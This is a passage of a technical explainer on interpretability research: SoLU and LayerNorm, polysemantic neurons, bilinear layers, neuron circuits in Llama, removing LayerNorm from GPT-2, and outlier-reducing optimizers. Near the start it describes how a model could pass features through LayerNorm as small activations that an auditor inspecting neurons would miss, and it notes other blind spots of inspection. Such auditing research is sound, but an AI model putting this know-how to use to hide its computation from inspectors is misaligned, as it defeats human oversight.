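After SoLU, the spread-out feature in the second row is only a quarter as long as the single-neuron feature in the first, but LayerNorm makes the two vectors the same length. In the third row, the spread-out feature nearly disappears because the single-neuron feature determines the scale. In a model, single-neuron features would therefore dominate whenever they are on, and spread-out features would have a large effect only when no single-neuron feature is on.

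The algebra makes the point more generally. The denominator of softmax is the same for every neuron, so LayerNorm cancels it:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x ⊙ exp(x)).

Competition between neurons through the denominator therefore changes the values an inspector sees before the LayerNorm, but not what the model computes. The exponential still affects the computation, favouring large inputs over small ones.

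### How strong the evidence for evasion is

The algebra proves that a model could pass overlapping features through the LayerNorm as small activations, though it is less certain that trained models do this. As the theory predicts, performance fell when SoLU suppressed such features and recovered when LayerNorm could restore them. But Elhage and colleagues added the LayerNorm because they expected it to help with the scale of activations and make training easier, which could explain some of the recovery.

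They also compared texts that activated a neuron at different strengths, before and after the LayerNorm. For neurons that seemed interpretable, many more texts did not fit the neuron's apparent meaning after the LayerNorm than before it, especially at low activations. One author checked this more carefully by sorting about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", mainly as descriptions of body parts, and found the same pattern. However, he checked only this neuron, and he knew whether each example came from before or after the LayerNorm.

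Evasion is therefore likely but unproven. A more direct test would be to set the weak activations to zero before the LayerNorm and measure how much the loss rises. If evasion occurs, an auditor who looked only at a SoLU layer's activations before the LayerNorm would find many readable neurons and might wrongly conclude that they represented everything the layer computes.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

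*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but many neurons still responded to several concepts.

The paper explains this with a small example. Four features, A to D, are equally common, and only one is present at a time. Each is followed by a different token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off.

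| Neuron turns on for | Prediction when on | Prediction when off | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | A, B, C or D | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| A | A | B, C or D | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 |
| A or B | A or B | C or D | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

In an example from Bricken and colleagues, a polysemantic neuron gives the lowest loss because the model does better by narrowing down every case a little than by getting one case exactly right. They concluded that architectural changes cannot make a language model fully monosemantic. The example depends on having too few neurons, since a model with three neurons could distinguish all four features and reach a loss of zero. But a language model probably has far more features than neurons, so adding neurons is unlikely to be enough. Sparse autoencoders train on squared error instead of next-token prediction, and squared error doesn't necessarily favour polysemantic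 units.

Neurons can also become polysemantic even when a model has at least as many neurons as features. Shi and colleagues review experiments on small models of this kind. Random starting weights can place several features on the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activations can keep them there. This sharing is an accident of training and does not help the model.

A neuron may also represent one concept that the inspector doesn't recognize. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a neuron that tracks entropy. The neuron's value rises when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix, so someone who had never heard of entropy would call the neuron polysemantic.

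Neurons can appear polysemantic for different reasons, which call for different remedies. More neurons or sparser activations might reduce superposition, and different starting weights might keep features from sharing a neuron by accident. A neuron that represents a single unfamiliar concept needs only a better explanation. An inspector can't tell which remedy applies just by counting polysemantic neurons.

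### ReLU, GELU and gated units

ReLU and GELU both act on one neuron at a time, but they differ in what an inactive neuron outputs. For an input of −1, ReLU gives exactly 0 and GELU gives about −0.16. An inspector can therefore ignore an inactive ReLU neuron, while thousands of inactive GELU neurons can each add a little to the output.

Many recent models use gated units, which compute two values for each neuron and multiply them:

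g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx).

In SwiGLU, the most common version, σ is the Swish function, z · sigmoid(βz), usually with β = 1. ReGLU uses ReLU instead. Gated units perform better than ordinary ones with the same number of parameters.

Gating makes a single neuron somewhat harder to describe, because its value can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. If Vx is 2, the gate is about 1.76, so the neuron's value is 5.3 when Wx is 3 and −5.3 when Wx is −3. A large negative value can be as important as a large positive one, and the two may occur in different contexts. An inspector who reads only the texts with the highest values would miss the texts where the value is strongly negative.

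### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer is a gated unit without σ, so each neuron simply multiplies two weighted sums of the input. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) show that an inspector can then analyse the layer directly from its weights. If w and v are one neuron's two weight vectors, its value is

(w · x)(v · x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x.

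The layer's output in any chosen direction is a weighted sum of such terms, so it has the form xᵀQx for a single matrix Q. Only the symmetric part of Q affects the result, because the rest cancels when x appears on both sides. The inspector can therefore rewrite the output as

xᵀQx = Σ λᵢ(eᵢ · x)²,

where the eᵢ are the eigenvectors of Q, which are at right angles to one another, and the λᵢ are its eigenvalues. Each term depends on one direction only. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, those few directions explain most of the output.

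Suppose a neuron computes x₁x₂, where x₁ is 1 after a negation such as "not" and x₂ is 1 in a negative context, such as one that calls for "bad". The decomposition gives

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

If only one input is 1, the two terms cancel. If both are 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0, so the neuron detects the combination.

Pearce and colleagues found nearly this circuit in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. One output feature became active when a negation was combined with negative sentiment, and raised the scores of words such as "good". Its matrix had one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66. These two terms alone correlated at 0.66 with the feature's activation. The researchers chose this example for its clarity. However, they also found that two eigenvectors approximated most features well in models of up to 335 million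 parameters, with correlations above 0.75 when the feature was active.

In a deep model, the inspector still needs other tools to find meaningful output directions, and Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. The quality of the autoencoder had a large effect. When they trained one 16 times as long, its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15, but the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59. An eigenvector also may not stand for a single concept.

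The cost of dropping σ was small. The table shows the loss of models with about 30 million parameters trained on the same stories.

| Comparison | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU needed 6% less data to reach the bilinear model's loss, but each step took longer, so the advantage disappeared at equal training time. A faster implementation could change this.

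Developers can also convert an existing model's SwiGLU layers to bilinear ones by lowering β to 0, which turns Swish into a linear function. Pearce and colleagues did this gradually to TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, during 400 million tokens of further training. Its loss ended about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same data without the change, which corresponds to a perplexity about 5% higher. The gap was still shrinking. These results suggest that bilinear layers worsen performance only slightly, but the models tested were far smaller than the ones people most want to audit.

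Bilinear layers don't make single neurons more readable. They let an inspector bypass the neurons and study whichever output direction matters.

### Selecting a few neurons

A network can also select neurons instead of applying an activation function. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) describes a layer in which a small gating network scores a large pool of neurons and uses only the eight with the highest scores. The pool's output is the sum of the selected neurons' outputs, weighted by their scores, and the full layer adds up several such pools. Neither the neurons nor the scores pass through an activation function, so each selected neuron's contribution is the product of two weighted sums of the input, as in a bilinear layer.

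Leaving out the activation function improved performance. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, perplexity was 18.2 without one and between 20.6 and 21.1 with Swish, GELU or ReLU. At equal training compute, the layer without an activation function was also competitive with ordinary, gated and mixture-of-experts layers.

Schug's study tested readability only in a four-layer model trained on children's stories. The model selected similar groups of neurons for related tokens, such as different names or forms of "to be". The closest matches for "dog" included other animals, but those for "wore" had no obvious connection. An inspector who knows which neurons the layer selected and how it weighted them has only a linear computation left to analyze. That doesn't explain why the layer selected those neurons, which the study covers in less detail.

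### Neurons and sparse autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet

By 2024, many researchers had given up on neurons in favour of sparse autoencoders. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They tested whether the resulting features merely duplicated individual neurons in earlier layers. For 82% of the features they sampled, no earlier neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

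The researchers also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote an explanation of each from examples, then used the explanation to predict its activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better on average for the features. The researchers also read through 50 of each themselves and found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

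This is good evidence that a typical feature is easier to describe than a typical neuron, but it doesn't show that the features describe the model completely. The autoencoders' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% could be unexplained. Neurons leave nothing out, because they are the values the model itself uses.

### Tracing circuits through neurons

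A circuit is a small part of a model that accounts for a particular behaviour. The usual reason for not building circuits from neurons is that interpretable features typically combine a very large number of neurons, so the circuit would be too large to study (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*).

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, which uses gated units. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like does", where the model must not be misled by "managers". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set all the others to their average values. If m is the difference between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms, the circuit's faithfulness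 is

(m with the circuit − m with every neuron averaged) / (m of the full model − m with every neuron averaged).

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit reproduces the model's preference. The researchers also ran the reverse test, averaging only the neurons in the circuit, which should remove the preference.

About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller for the same accuracy.

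Arora and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier results to two choices. First, they measured neurons before the feed-forward network's final matrix mixes them together, while earlier comparisons used the output after that matrix. This change made the circuits about 100 times smaller, which is perhaps the most direct evidence that the axes created by the activation function help an inspector. Second, they used a better method of estimating each neuron's effect, which holds the gates, attention weights and normalization factors fixed so that the rest of the computation is linear. They used this approximation only to choose neurons and ran the final tests on the unmodified model.

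The researchers then traced how a chat version of the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful. They sorted these into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's values changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

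These interventions provide stronger evidence than describing when a neuron is active, but they cover only a small part of the circuit. The researchers chose the 23 neurons for being easy to interpret, and the other 234 remain largely unexplained. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to understand easily.

Neurons can also be useful in older models without gates. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) used only GPT-2 small's weights and one sample text to find hundreds of first-layer neurons that respond to general properties of the surrounding text, including some that were inactive on the sample. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may have helped newer models store more features while keeping their neurons sparse, but testing this would require models that are identical except for the gates.

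The results for Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama are compatible because the researchers asked different questions. Templeton and colleagues asked whether a randomly chosen neuron has a simple description across all kinds of text, while Arora and colleagues asked whether a few neurons control one behaviour. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars has no simple description, but it can still belong to a small circuit for answering questions about cats, where its response to cars never matters. An inspector can therefore use the neuron to explain those answers. Predicting the model's behaviour in new situations is harder, because the neuron's other meanings may then affect the output.

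## How normalization obstructs attribution, and what removing it gains

Arora and colleagues held the normalization factors fixed when they estimated how much each neuron contributed to an answer. Inspectors often make this approximation, but every component that writes to the residual stream affects the value a normalization layer divides by, so it can change how later layers read everything else in the stream.

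### An example with two components

Suppose one component writes (3, 0) to the residual stream and another writes (0, 4), so the residual vector is (3, 4). For simplicity, let normalization divide the vector by its length, which is 5. The next layer then reads (0.6, 0.8). Without the first component, the vector would be (0, 4), with length 4, and the next layer would read (0, 1). The first component therefore lowers the second coordinate from 1 to 0.8 without writing anything to it.

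| | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized vector | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Normalized vector without the first component | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of the first component | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Estimated effect with the scale held fixed | 0.6 | 0 |

An inspector who holds the scale fixed divides (3, 0) by 5 and gives the component no credit for the change in the second coordinate. If r is the residual vector, c is the component's contribution and s(r) is the size of r, the estimate misses

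(r − c)(1/s(r) − 1/s(r − c)).

The first factor is everything the other components wrote, and the second is the component's effect on the scale. The error is therefore largest for components that greatly change the vector's length, and for tokens that the rest of the stream strongly promotes or suppresses.

The fixed-scale estimates do have the advantage of adding up to the full normalized vector. The two components get (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8), which sum to (0.6, 0.8). The effects of removing each component separately are (0.6, −0.2) and (−0.4, 0.8), which sum to only (0.2, 0.6). An inspector who wants to predict the effect of removing a component therefore has to give up estimates that add up.

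Normalization can also make a component look less important than it is. Suppose a token's score is the sum of the two normalized coordinates, or 1.4. The first component contributes 0.6 of this, but removing it lowers the score only to 1, because normalization then raises the second coordinate from 0.8 to 1. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation for attention heads, using the 2% of tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect. Changes in the final LayerNorm's scale canceled around 30% of the direct effect, on average across many layers. This average is rough because the researchers had to cap extreme values at 0 and 100%.

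Some neurons affect the output almost entirely by changing the normalization scale. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in the last layer that write mostly in directions with almost no direct effect on the output head's scores. In the example, (3, 0) would be such a contribution if the output head used only the second coordinate. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and one has a logit 2 higher than the other when the neuron is off. Turning the neuron on shrinks the difference to 1.6, which lowers the leading token's probability from 88% to 83% without changing the ranking. An estimate that holds the scale fixed assigns these neurons almost no effect, even though they make the model less certain. They appear in both GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B.

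### Replacing the divisor with a constant

In a trained model, an engineer can merge every part of a LayerNorm into the neighbouring matrices except the division by the standard deviation σ. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced σ with a constant in GPT-2 Small. Doing this in all layers at once broke the model irreparably, but the model recovered when he changed the layers gradually and fine-tuned between changes. The final loss was 0.03 higher on web text and 0.05 higher on The Pile, a more varied collection. He estimated that a 0.05 increase is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters.

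Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to the 1.5-billion-parameter XL model. They replaced each LayerNorm with

γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ̄ + β,

where σ̄ is the average standard deviation over tokens at the moment of replacement and stays fixed afterwards. They started with the layers before the feed-forward networks, then replaced those before the queries and keys, those before the values, and finally the one before the output head. Between replacements, they fine-tuned the model for two to six steps.

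A single constant works badly if some tokens' vectors are much larger than others, as the first token's usually is. Baroni and colleagues therefore added an auxiliary loss,

λ · average of (σₜ − σ̂)²,

where σₜ is the standard deviation of token t's final residual vector, σ̂ is the average of these values over ordinary tokens, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An earlier version without this term worked for GPT-2 Small but not for the larger models.

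Removing LayerNorm took little compute. GPT-2 Small needed about 157 million tokens and 1.5 GPU-hours, and GPT-2 XL needed about 413 million tokens and 26 GPU-hours. XL has about 12 times as many parameters but needed only 2.6 times as much data. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the models for the same number of steps with LayerNorm in place. The table compares the losses on web text and on a filtered version of The Pile, which excludes sequences containing tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning data.

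| Model | Web text, with LayerNorm | Web text, without | Filtered Pile, with LayerNorm | Filtered Pile, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The increases range from about 0.01 to 0.07. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap, so LayerNorm seems to provide a small but lasting benefit. On the filtered Pile, the original models did better than either fine-tuned version, and the increase relative to the original models was 0.03 to 0.10.

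### Failures on unusual text

On the unfiltered Pile, the XL model without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.47 for the control. The median loss without LayerNorm was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01. Three of the 10,000 test sequences caused nearly all the increase in the average. They contained combinations of tabs, page breaks and blank lines that were missing from the fine-tuning data, and the loss on some tokens reached millions.

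A final normalization layer makes losses this large impossible in practice, because it gives every vector a standard size and so limits how large the scores can become. If a constant divisor replaces it, a vector a thousand times too long produces scores a thousand times too large. This matters for safety work because an auditor may be most interested in how a model behaves on unusual inputs.

*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) explains why training makes this problem worse. With a final normalization layer, the model can't lower its loss by making the last residual vector longer. Without that layer, doubling the vector doubles every score, which lowers the loss whenever the correct token has the highest score. If that token has probability p and its score exceeds the next highest by m, the loss falls at a rate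 of at least (1 − p)m per unit increase in the log of the vector's length, so training keeps pushing the scores up.

Kanavalau and colleagues address this by penalizing the difference between the vector's size and a fixed target. Baroni and colleagues' auxiliary loss instead compares each token with the current average, which can itself drift upwards. Kanavalau and colleagues also removed all the normalization layers together, by gradually shifting weight from the normalized vector to a version with a constant scale. Their XL model without normalization had a loss of 2.65 on The Pile, which is clearly worse than the control's 2.47 but shows that the extreme failures are avoidable.

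They also tested a safer version, which keeps only the final normalization layer and has a loss of 2.53. But that layer is the one that makes direct logit attribution inexact.

### Direct logit attribution becomes exact

Direct logit attribution estimates an attention head's effect while holding the final LayerNorm scale fixed. Baroni and colleagues compared this estimate with the actual effect of removing the head's output from the final sum, using 1,000 sequences from the filtered Pile. They divided the average error by the average size of the actual effect. The resulting error was 49% in the original GPT-2 Small (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%), 58% in the fine-tuned control and 0 in the model without LayerNorm.

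The zero follows from the algebra, because only a linear map remains between the final sum and the scores. The 49% is more informative because it shows how unreliable a common approximation can be in an ordinary model.

Even so, an inspector can measure these direct effects without altering the model. Subtracting a head's output from the final vector, normalizing again and applying the output head gives the exact effect in the original model and takes little compute. Removing LayerNorm makes the effects additive, so a head's contribution to a score is a single number that doesn't depend on which other heads the inspector has removed. The head's influence through later layers is still as hard to calculate as before.

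### Attribution patching does not improve

Activation patching measures a component's total effect, including its influence through later layers. An inspector might run a model on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and on the same sentence with the names swapped. Copying one activation from the first run into the second shows how much that activation affects the choice of name. This is accurate but slow, because every activation needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient:

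f(a + δ) − f(a) ≈ ∇f(a) · δ,

where a is the activation, δ is the change to it and f measures the model's preference between the two names.

Normalization seemed a likely cause of the errors in attribution patching's estimates. If an inspector replaces (3, 4) with (−3, −4), the normalized vector reverses direction, which could completely change the output. But making the vector slightly shorter doesn't change its normalized version, so the gradient in that direction is zero and attribution patching predicts no effect.

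Baroni and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on 480 prompts of this kind, patching the residual stream before each layer. Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate. The average improvement per layer was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers, so the estimates were, if anything, slightly worse.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) offer a likely explanation. They split the error into a main term, ½δᵀHδ, and a smaller remainder. H contains the second derivatives of f, so it reflects how nonlinearly the rest of the network responds to the change. Across three model families, this curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the patched component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Zhang and Wang treat LayerNorm as nearly linear over its usual range, which would leave attention and the activation functions as the main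 sources of error. This agrees with the GPT-2 result, although they didn't test it by removing LayerNorm.

Better estimates may therefore help more than modifying the model. Calculating the main error term and correcting for it in five small steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the gradient calculation, treating normalization scales, attention weights and part of each activation function as constants. This raised the correlation with activation patching from 0.006 to 0.956 for the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large.

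RelP holds the normalization scale fixed, although doing so caused large errors in direct logit attribution. The results are compatible because correlation depends on the relative sizes of the effects, so it doesn't fall when every estimate is off by the same factor. RelP also changes several other parts of the calculation, so the improvement can't be credited to its treatment of normalization alone.

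### Changes to first tokens and confidence

Removing LayerNorm also changed how the models work. In the original GPT-2 Medium, attention in one early layer increases the length of the first token's vector from about 500 to 3,600. Without LayerNorm, the length stays between about 300 and 500 in every layer, similar to that of other tokens' vectors. The auxiliary loss encourages this, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without that loss.

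Attention sinks mostly survived. The share of heads in which the first token received at least 30% of the attention fell only from 55% to 45%. A very large first-token vector is therefore unnecessary for most sinks, at least in a model that had already learned to use them.

Confidence neurons stopped working without LayerNorm, as the theory predicts. Baroni and colleagues identified them as neurons with large output weights that affect all tokens' scores almost equally. The same three neurons ranked highest in GPT-2 Medium with and without LayerNorm. The test was to replace their activations with average values and measure the loss and the entropy of the predictions, which is lower when the model spreads its probability over fewer tokens. In the original model, this lowered entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only about 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, it changed neither.

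That model was also overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original, and its calibration error rose from 0.019 to 0.034. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. (The paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, but the confidence interval beside it, 0.018 to 0.020, implies 0.019.)

The lost neurons explain only part of the difference. Disabling the top three of these neurons in the fine-tuned control of GPT-2 Small gave it the same entropy as the model without LayerNorm, but their losses still differed by about 0.06. The pressure towards larger scores that Kanavalau and colleagues describe could be another cause. Fine-tuning also has an effect. In GPT-2 XL, the control was slightly more confident than the model without LayerNorm, and calibration error rose only from 0.022 to 0.025.

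### Whether the findings apply to the original model

An inspector who studies a model with its LayerNorm removed gets exact answers, but about a model slightly different from the original. Heimersheim didn't know whether such findings would transfer to the original, though he thought results from other techniques suggested they might. Baroni and colleagues describe the two models' internals as similar but recommend caution.

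Findings from the altered GPT-2 Medium may not apply to the original. Someone who studied only the altered model would see that the three confidence neurons have large weights but no effect on the output, and might conclude that they do nothing, when in the original they regulate confidence. Conclusions about how the model handles the first token or unusual text could be wrong for similar reasons.

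Some findings from the altered model probably transfer to the original, since the models have similar losses and activation patching gave similar patterns in all three versions of GPT-2 Small. But similar behaviour doesn't guarantee the same mechanism, so the altered model is most useful for generating hypotheses, which an inspector can test by intervening on the original.

Deploying the altered model would avoid this problem, because the inspected model would be the one people use. Heimersheim doesn't expect developers to do this, since a loss increase of 0.05 is significant by current standards. Developers would also have to fix the altered model's failures on unusual text.

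### Dynamic Tanh and its successors

Developers could instead train a model without standard normalization from the start. Dynamic Tanh, or γ tanh(αx) + β, has been the most prominent proposal. *Transformers without Normalization* based it on the observation that LayerNorm's outputs, plotted against its inputs, often form an S-shaped curve.

Dynamic Tanh solves the problem in the (3, 4) example, because removing (3, 0) no longer changes the second coordinate. However, components still interact when they write to the same coordinate. Suppose one component adds 3, another adds 4, and α is 0.2. Ignoring γ and β, the output is tanh(1.4), or 0.89. Removing the 3 lowers it by 0.22 and removing the 4 lowers it by 0.35, so the two effects add up to 0.57 rather than 0.89.

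In a real model, most components write to many of the same coordinates, so attribution would still be approximate. Holding the nonlinearity fixed also requires one number per coordinate for each token, whereas RMSNorm requires only one number per token. Because tanh is nearly linear close to zero, the approximation might work well for most values but badly for extreme ones. Baroni and colleagues similarly object that Dynamic Tanh is still a nonlinear function whose role nobody understands.

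Evidence on its performance is mixed. The table adds three sets of results to the earlier set from *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) varied the amount of training data, and *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared several replacement functions.

| Source | Parameters | Training data | Loss with normalization | Loss with Dynamic Tanh |
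|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Transformers without Normalization* | 7 billion | 200 billion tokens | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| *Transformers without Normalization* | 70 billion | 200 billion tokens | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* | 2 billion | 120 billion tokens | 1.96 | 2.22 |
| Chen and colleagues | 124 million | Web text | 2.94 | 2.97 |
| *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* | 64 million | 1 million tokens | 9.38 | 6.82 |
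| *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* | 64 million | 118 million tokens | 3.63 | 4.31 |

The large improvement with 1 million tokens is misleading because the normalized model had memorized its tiny training set, and Dynamic Tanh limited the memorization. With more data, which is closer to how developers train language models, Dynamic Tanh did worse. The much lower learning rate it needed in the 2-billion-parameter study may partly explain why the two largest studies disagree. Adding learned gates that rescale the activations narrowed the gap to 0.018, but gates that respond to the input would make components depend on one another again.

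Chen and colleagues' replacement, Derf, computes γ erf(αx + s) + β, where erf is another S-shaped function and s is a learned shift. In their only language test, on the 124-million-parameter model, it matched LayerNorm's loss of 2.94. For attribution, it has the same advantages and drawbacks as Dynamic Tanh. Byun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent*, call Dynamic Tanh fragile in deep models and use the data to keep the inputs to tanh within a suitable range. They report that training is stable and 1.6% faster than with RMSNorm. If the range depends on a token's whole vector, however, their method brings back the coupling that Dynamic Tanh removed.

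An inspector would prefer a purely linear replacement for LayerNorm, but Chen and colleagues could not train an image classifier with one from scratch. When they limited the linear function's output to between −1 and 1, the classifier matched the 82.3% accuracy of the LayerNorm version. This limited function might suit inspectors better than tanh, because it is exactly linear wherever no coordinate reaches the limit, but it would first need testing in language models.

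He and colleagues' Outlier Protected block lets components read the residual stream linearly from the start of training, and it matched a standard model at 1.2 billion parameters. If a model built from these blocks had no final normalization layer, its components' direct contributions to the scores would add up exactly. Effects that pass through later attention modules would still be hard to attribute, partly because of QK-Norm.

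## Recipes for training without outlier dimensions, and what they cost

The Outlier Protected block from He and colleagues reduces outlier dimensions by changing the architecture. Most other recipes change the optimizer, because Adam's separate step size for each weight favours the axes in which the program stores the weights. The designers of these recipes mainly want models that still work in low precision, and they often describe the change as having almost no downside. The recipes could also help an auditor, but less so if they only spread a dominant direction over many coordinates instead of removing it.

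### OrthoAdam

*From Attention to Activation* introduced OrthoAdam to combine Adam's speed with the low kurtosis of SGD. Before training, OrthoAdam draws a random orthogonal matrix Q for each weight matrix and keeps it fixed. If g is the gradient, each training step then has three parts:

1. Rotate the gradient: ḡ = Qg.
2. Update Adam's two running averages with ḡ and compute Adam's step s̄ from them.
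3. Rotate the step back, s = Qᵀs̄, and subtract ηs from the weights.

The architecture stays the same, so the trained model runs at normal speed. Each weight matrix has its own Q, so Adam's axes differ from layer to layer, much as in Elhage and colleagues' model with independent rotations.

The table compares standard GPT-2 models with models that use both OrthoAdam and softmax-1, the modified attention function that lets a head attend to almost nothing.

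| Parameters | Perplexity, standard | Perplexity, both changes | First-token kurtosis, standard | First-token kurtosis, both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 31.9 | 31.8 | 314 | 7.6 |
| 130 million | 22.9 | 22.8 | 515 | 10.1 |
| 350 million | 16.4 | 16.3 | 820 | 3.1 |
| 1.4 billion | 13.4 | 13.3 | 1,657 | 3.1 |

On later tokens, kurtosis in the largest model fell from 352 to 3.0. Compressing that model's weights to 4 bits raised perplexity by only 0.3, compared with over 3,500 for the standard model.

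OrthoAdam alone removed most of the outliers on later tokens in GPT-2, but it doesn't do so in every architecture. In a 130-million-parameter model with the Llama 2 architecture, OrthoAdam alone left kurtosis on later tokens at 170, and softmax-1 alone left it at 181. Using both reduced it to 6.9.

The largest activations give some evidence about whether the big values disappeared or only spread out. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the largest value on the first token fell from about 56,800 to 182. Spreading 56,800 evenly across the model's 2,048 coordinates without changing the vector's length would still leave about 1,255 (56,800/√2,048) in each, so most of the large component must have disappeared. In the 130-million-parameter model, the largest value on later tokens fell only from 1,015 to 262, which spreading alone could explain.

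Average cosine similarity would be a better test than vector length, because a shorter vector can still have a dominant direction if its other components have shrunk too.

### Whether random rotation slows Adam

The perplexities in the table suggest that OrthoAdam does not impair training. This seems to conflict with Maes and colleagues' finding that randomly rotating Adam's gradients slowed the training of a similar GPT-2 model by 16%.

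Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. The runs compared in the table differ in both attention function and optimizer, and softmax-1 alone lowered perplexity by 0.2 or 0.3. *From Attention to Activation* also includes nine pairs of runs that differ only in the optimizer. OrthoAdam had higher perplexity in eight, by 0.1 to 0.5, and tied in the ninth. Any one of these gaps could be chance, but together they suggest that OrthoAdam slightly raises perplexity.

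This penalty is consistent with a modest slowdown. Training the 130-million-parameter model eight times as long with Adam lowered its perplexity from 26.6 to 22.7. If perplexity falls steadily with the logarithm of training length, a 16% slowdown should raise it by about 0.3. OrthoAdam's penalty for GPT-2 models of this size was 0.1 or 0.2, which corresponds very roughly to a slowdown of 5 to 12%.

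The two methods also differ in which parameters they mix. Maes and colleagues' 16% figure comes from a global rotation, which randomly divides all the model's parameters into groups of 768 and rotates each group, so it mixes weights from different layers. OrthoAdam never mixes weights from different matrices, and in the matrices that write to the residual stream, it mixes only the residual coordinates. Maes and colleagues found that rotating within each layer did less harm than rotating globally.

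Maes and colleagues also rotated one type of layer at a time. Most types made little difference, but rotating the embeddings or the value matrices in attention slowed training noticeably. For the embeddings, the slowdown disappeared when the rotation mixed only weights belonging to the same token. They suspect this is because some tokens are much more common than others. Adam normally gives a rare token's weights larger steps to make up for their small gradients, and it can't do this if a rotation mixes them with the weights of common tokens.

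This suggests why a rotation can reduce outliers with little harm to training. Adam probably gains much of its speed from treating different tokens and layers differently. Elhage and colleagues' rotations suggested that it gains little from treating residual coordinates differently, and a rotation confined to those coordinates removes only that difference in treatment. Neither paper tests this explanation directly. Doing so would require trying both OrthoAdam's rotations and global rotations in the same model.

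OrthoAdam also needs extra computation for the rotations. Together with softmax-1, it reduced training speed from 7.5 to 6.0 steps per second at 130 million parameters and from 3.3 to 3.0 at 350 million. At 1.4 billion there was no slowdown, and memory use rose by 5%.

### Shampoo and SOAP

Random axes remove the advantage of the storage axes but are no better themselves. Shampoo and SOAP instead learn their axes from the gradients. For each weight matrix with gradient G, they keep running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG. The eigenvectors of these averages are the directions along which the gradient's components are uncorrelated.

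Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2025) showed in *SOAP* that one version of Shampoo is equivalent to rotating the gradient into the basis of these eigenvectors, applying Adafactor, and rotating back. Their optimizer, SOAP, does the same with Adam instead of Adafactor.

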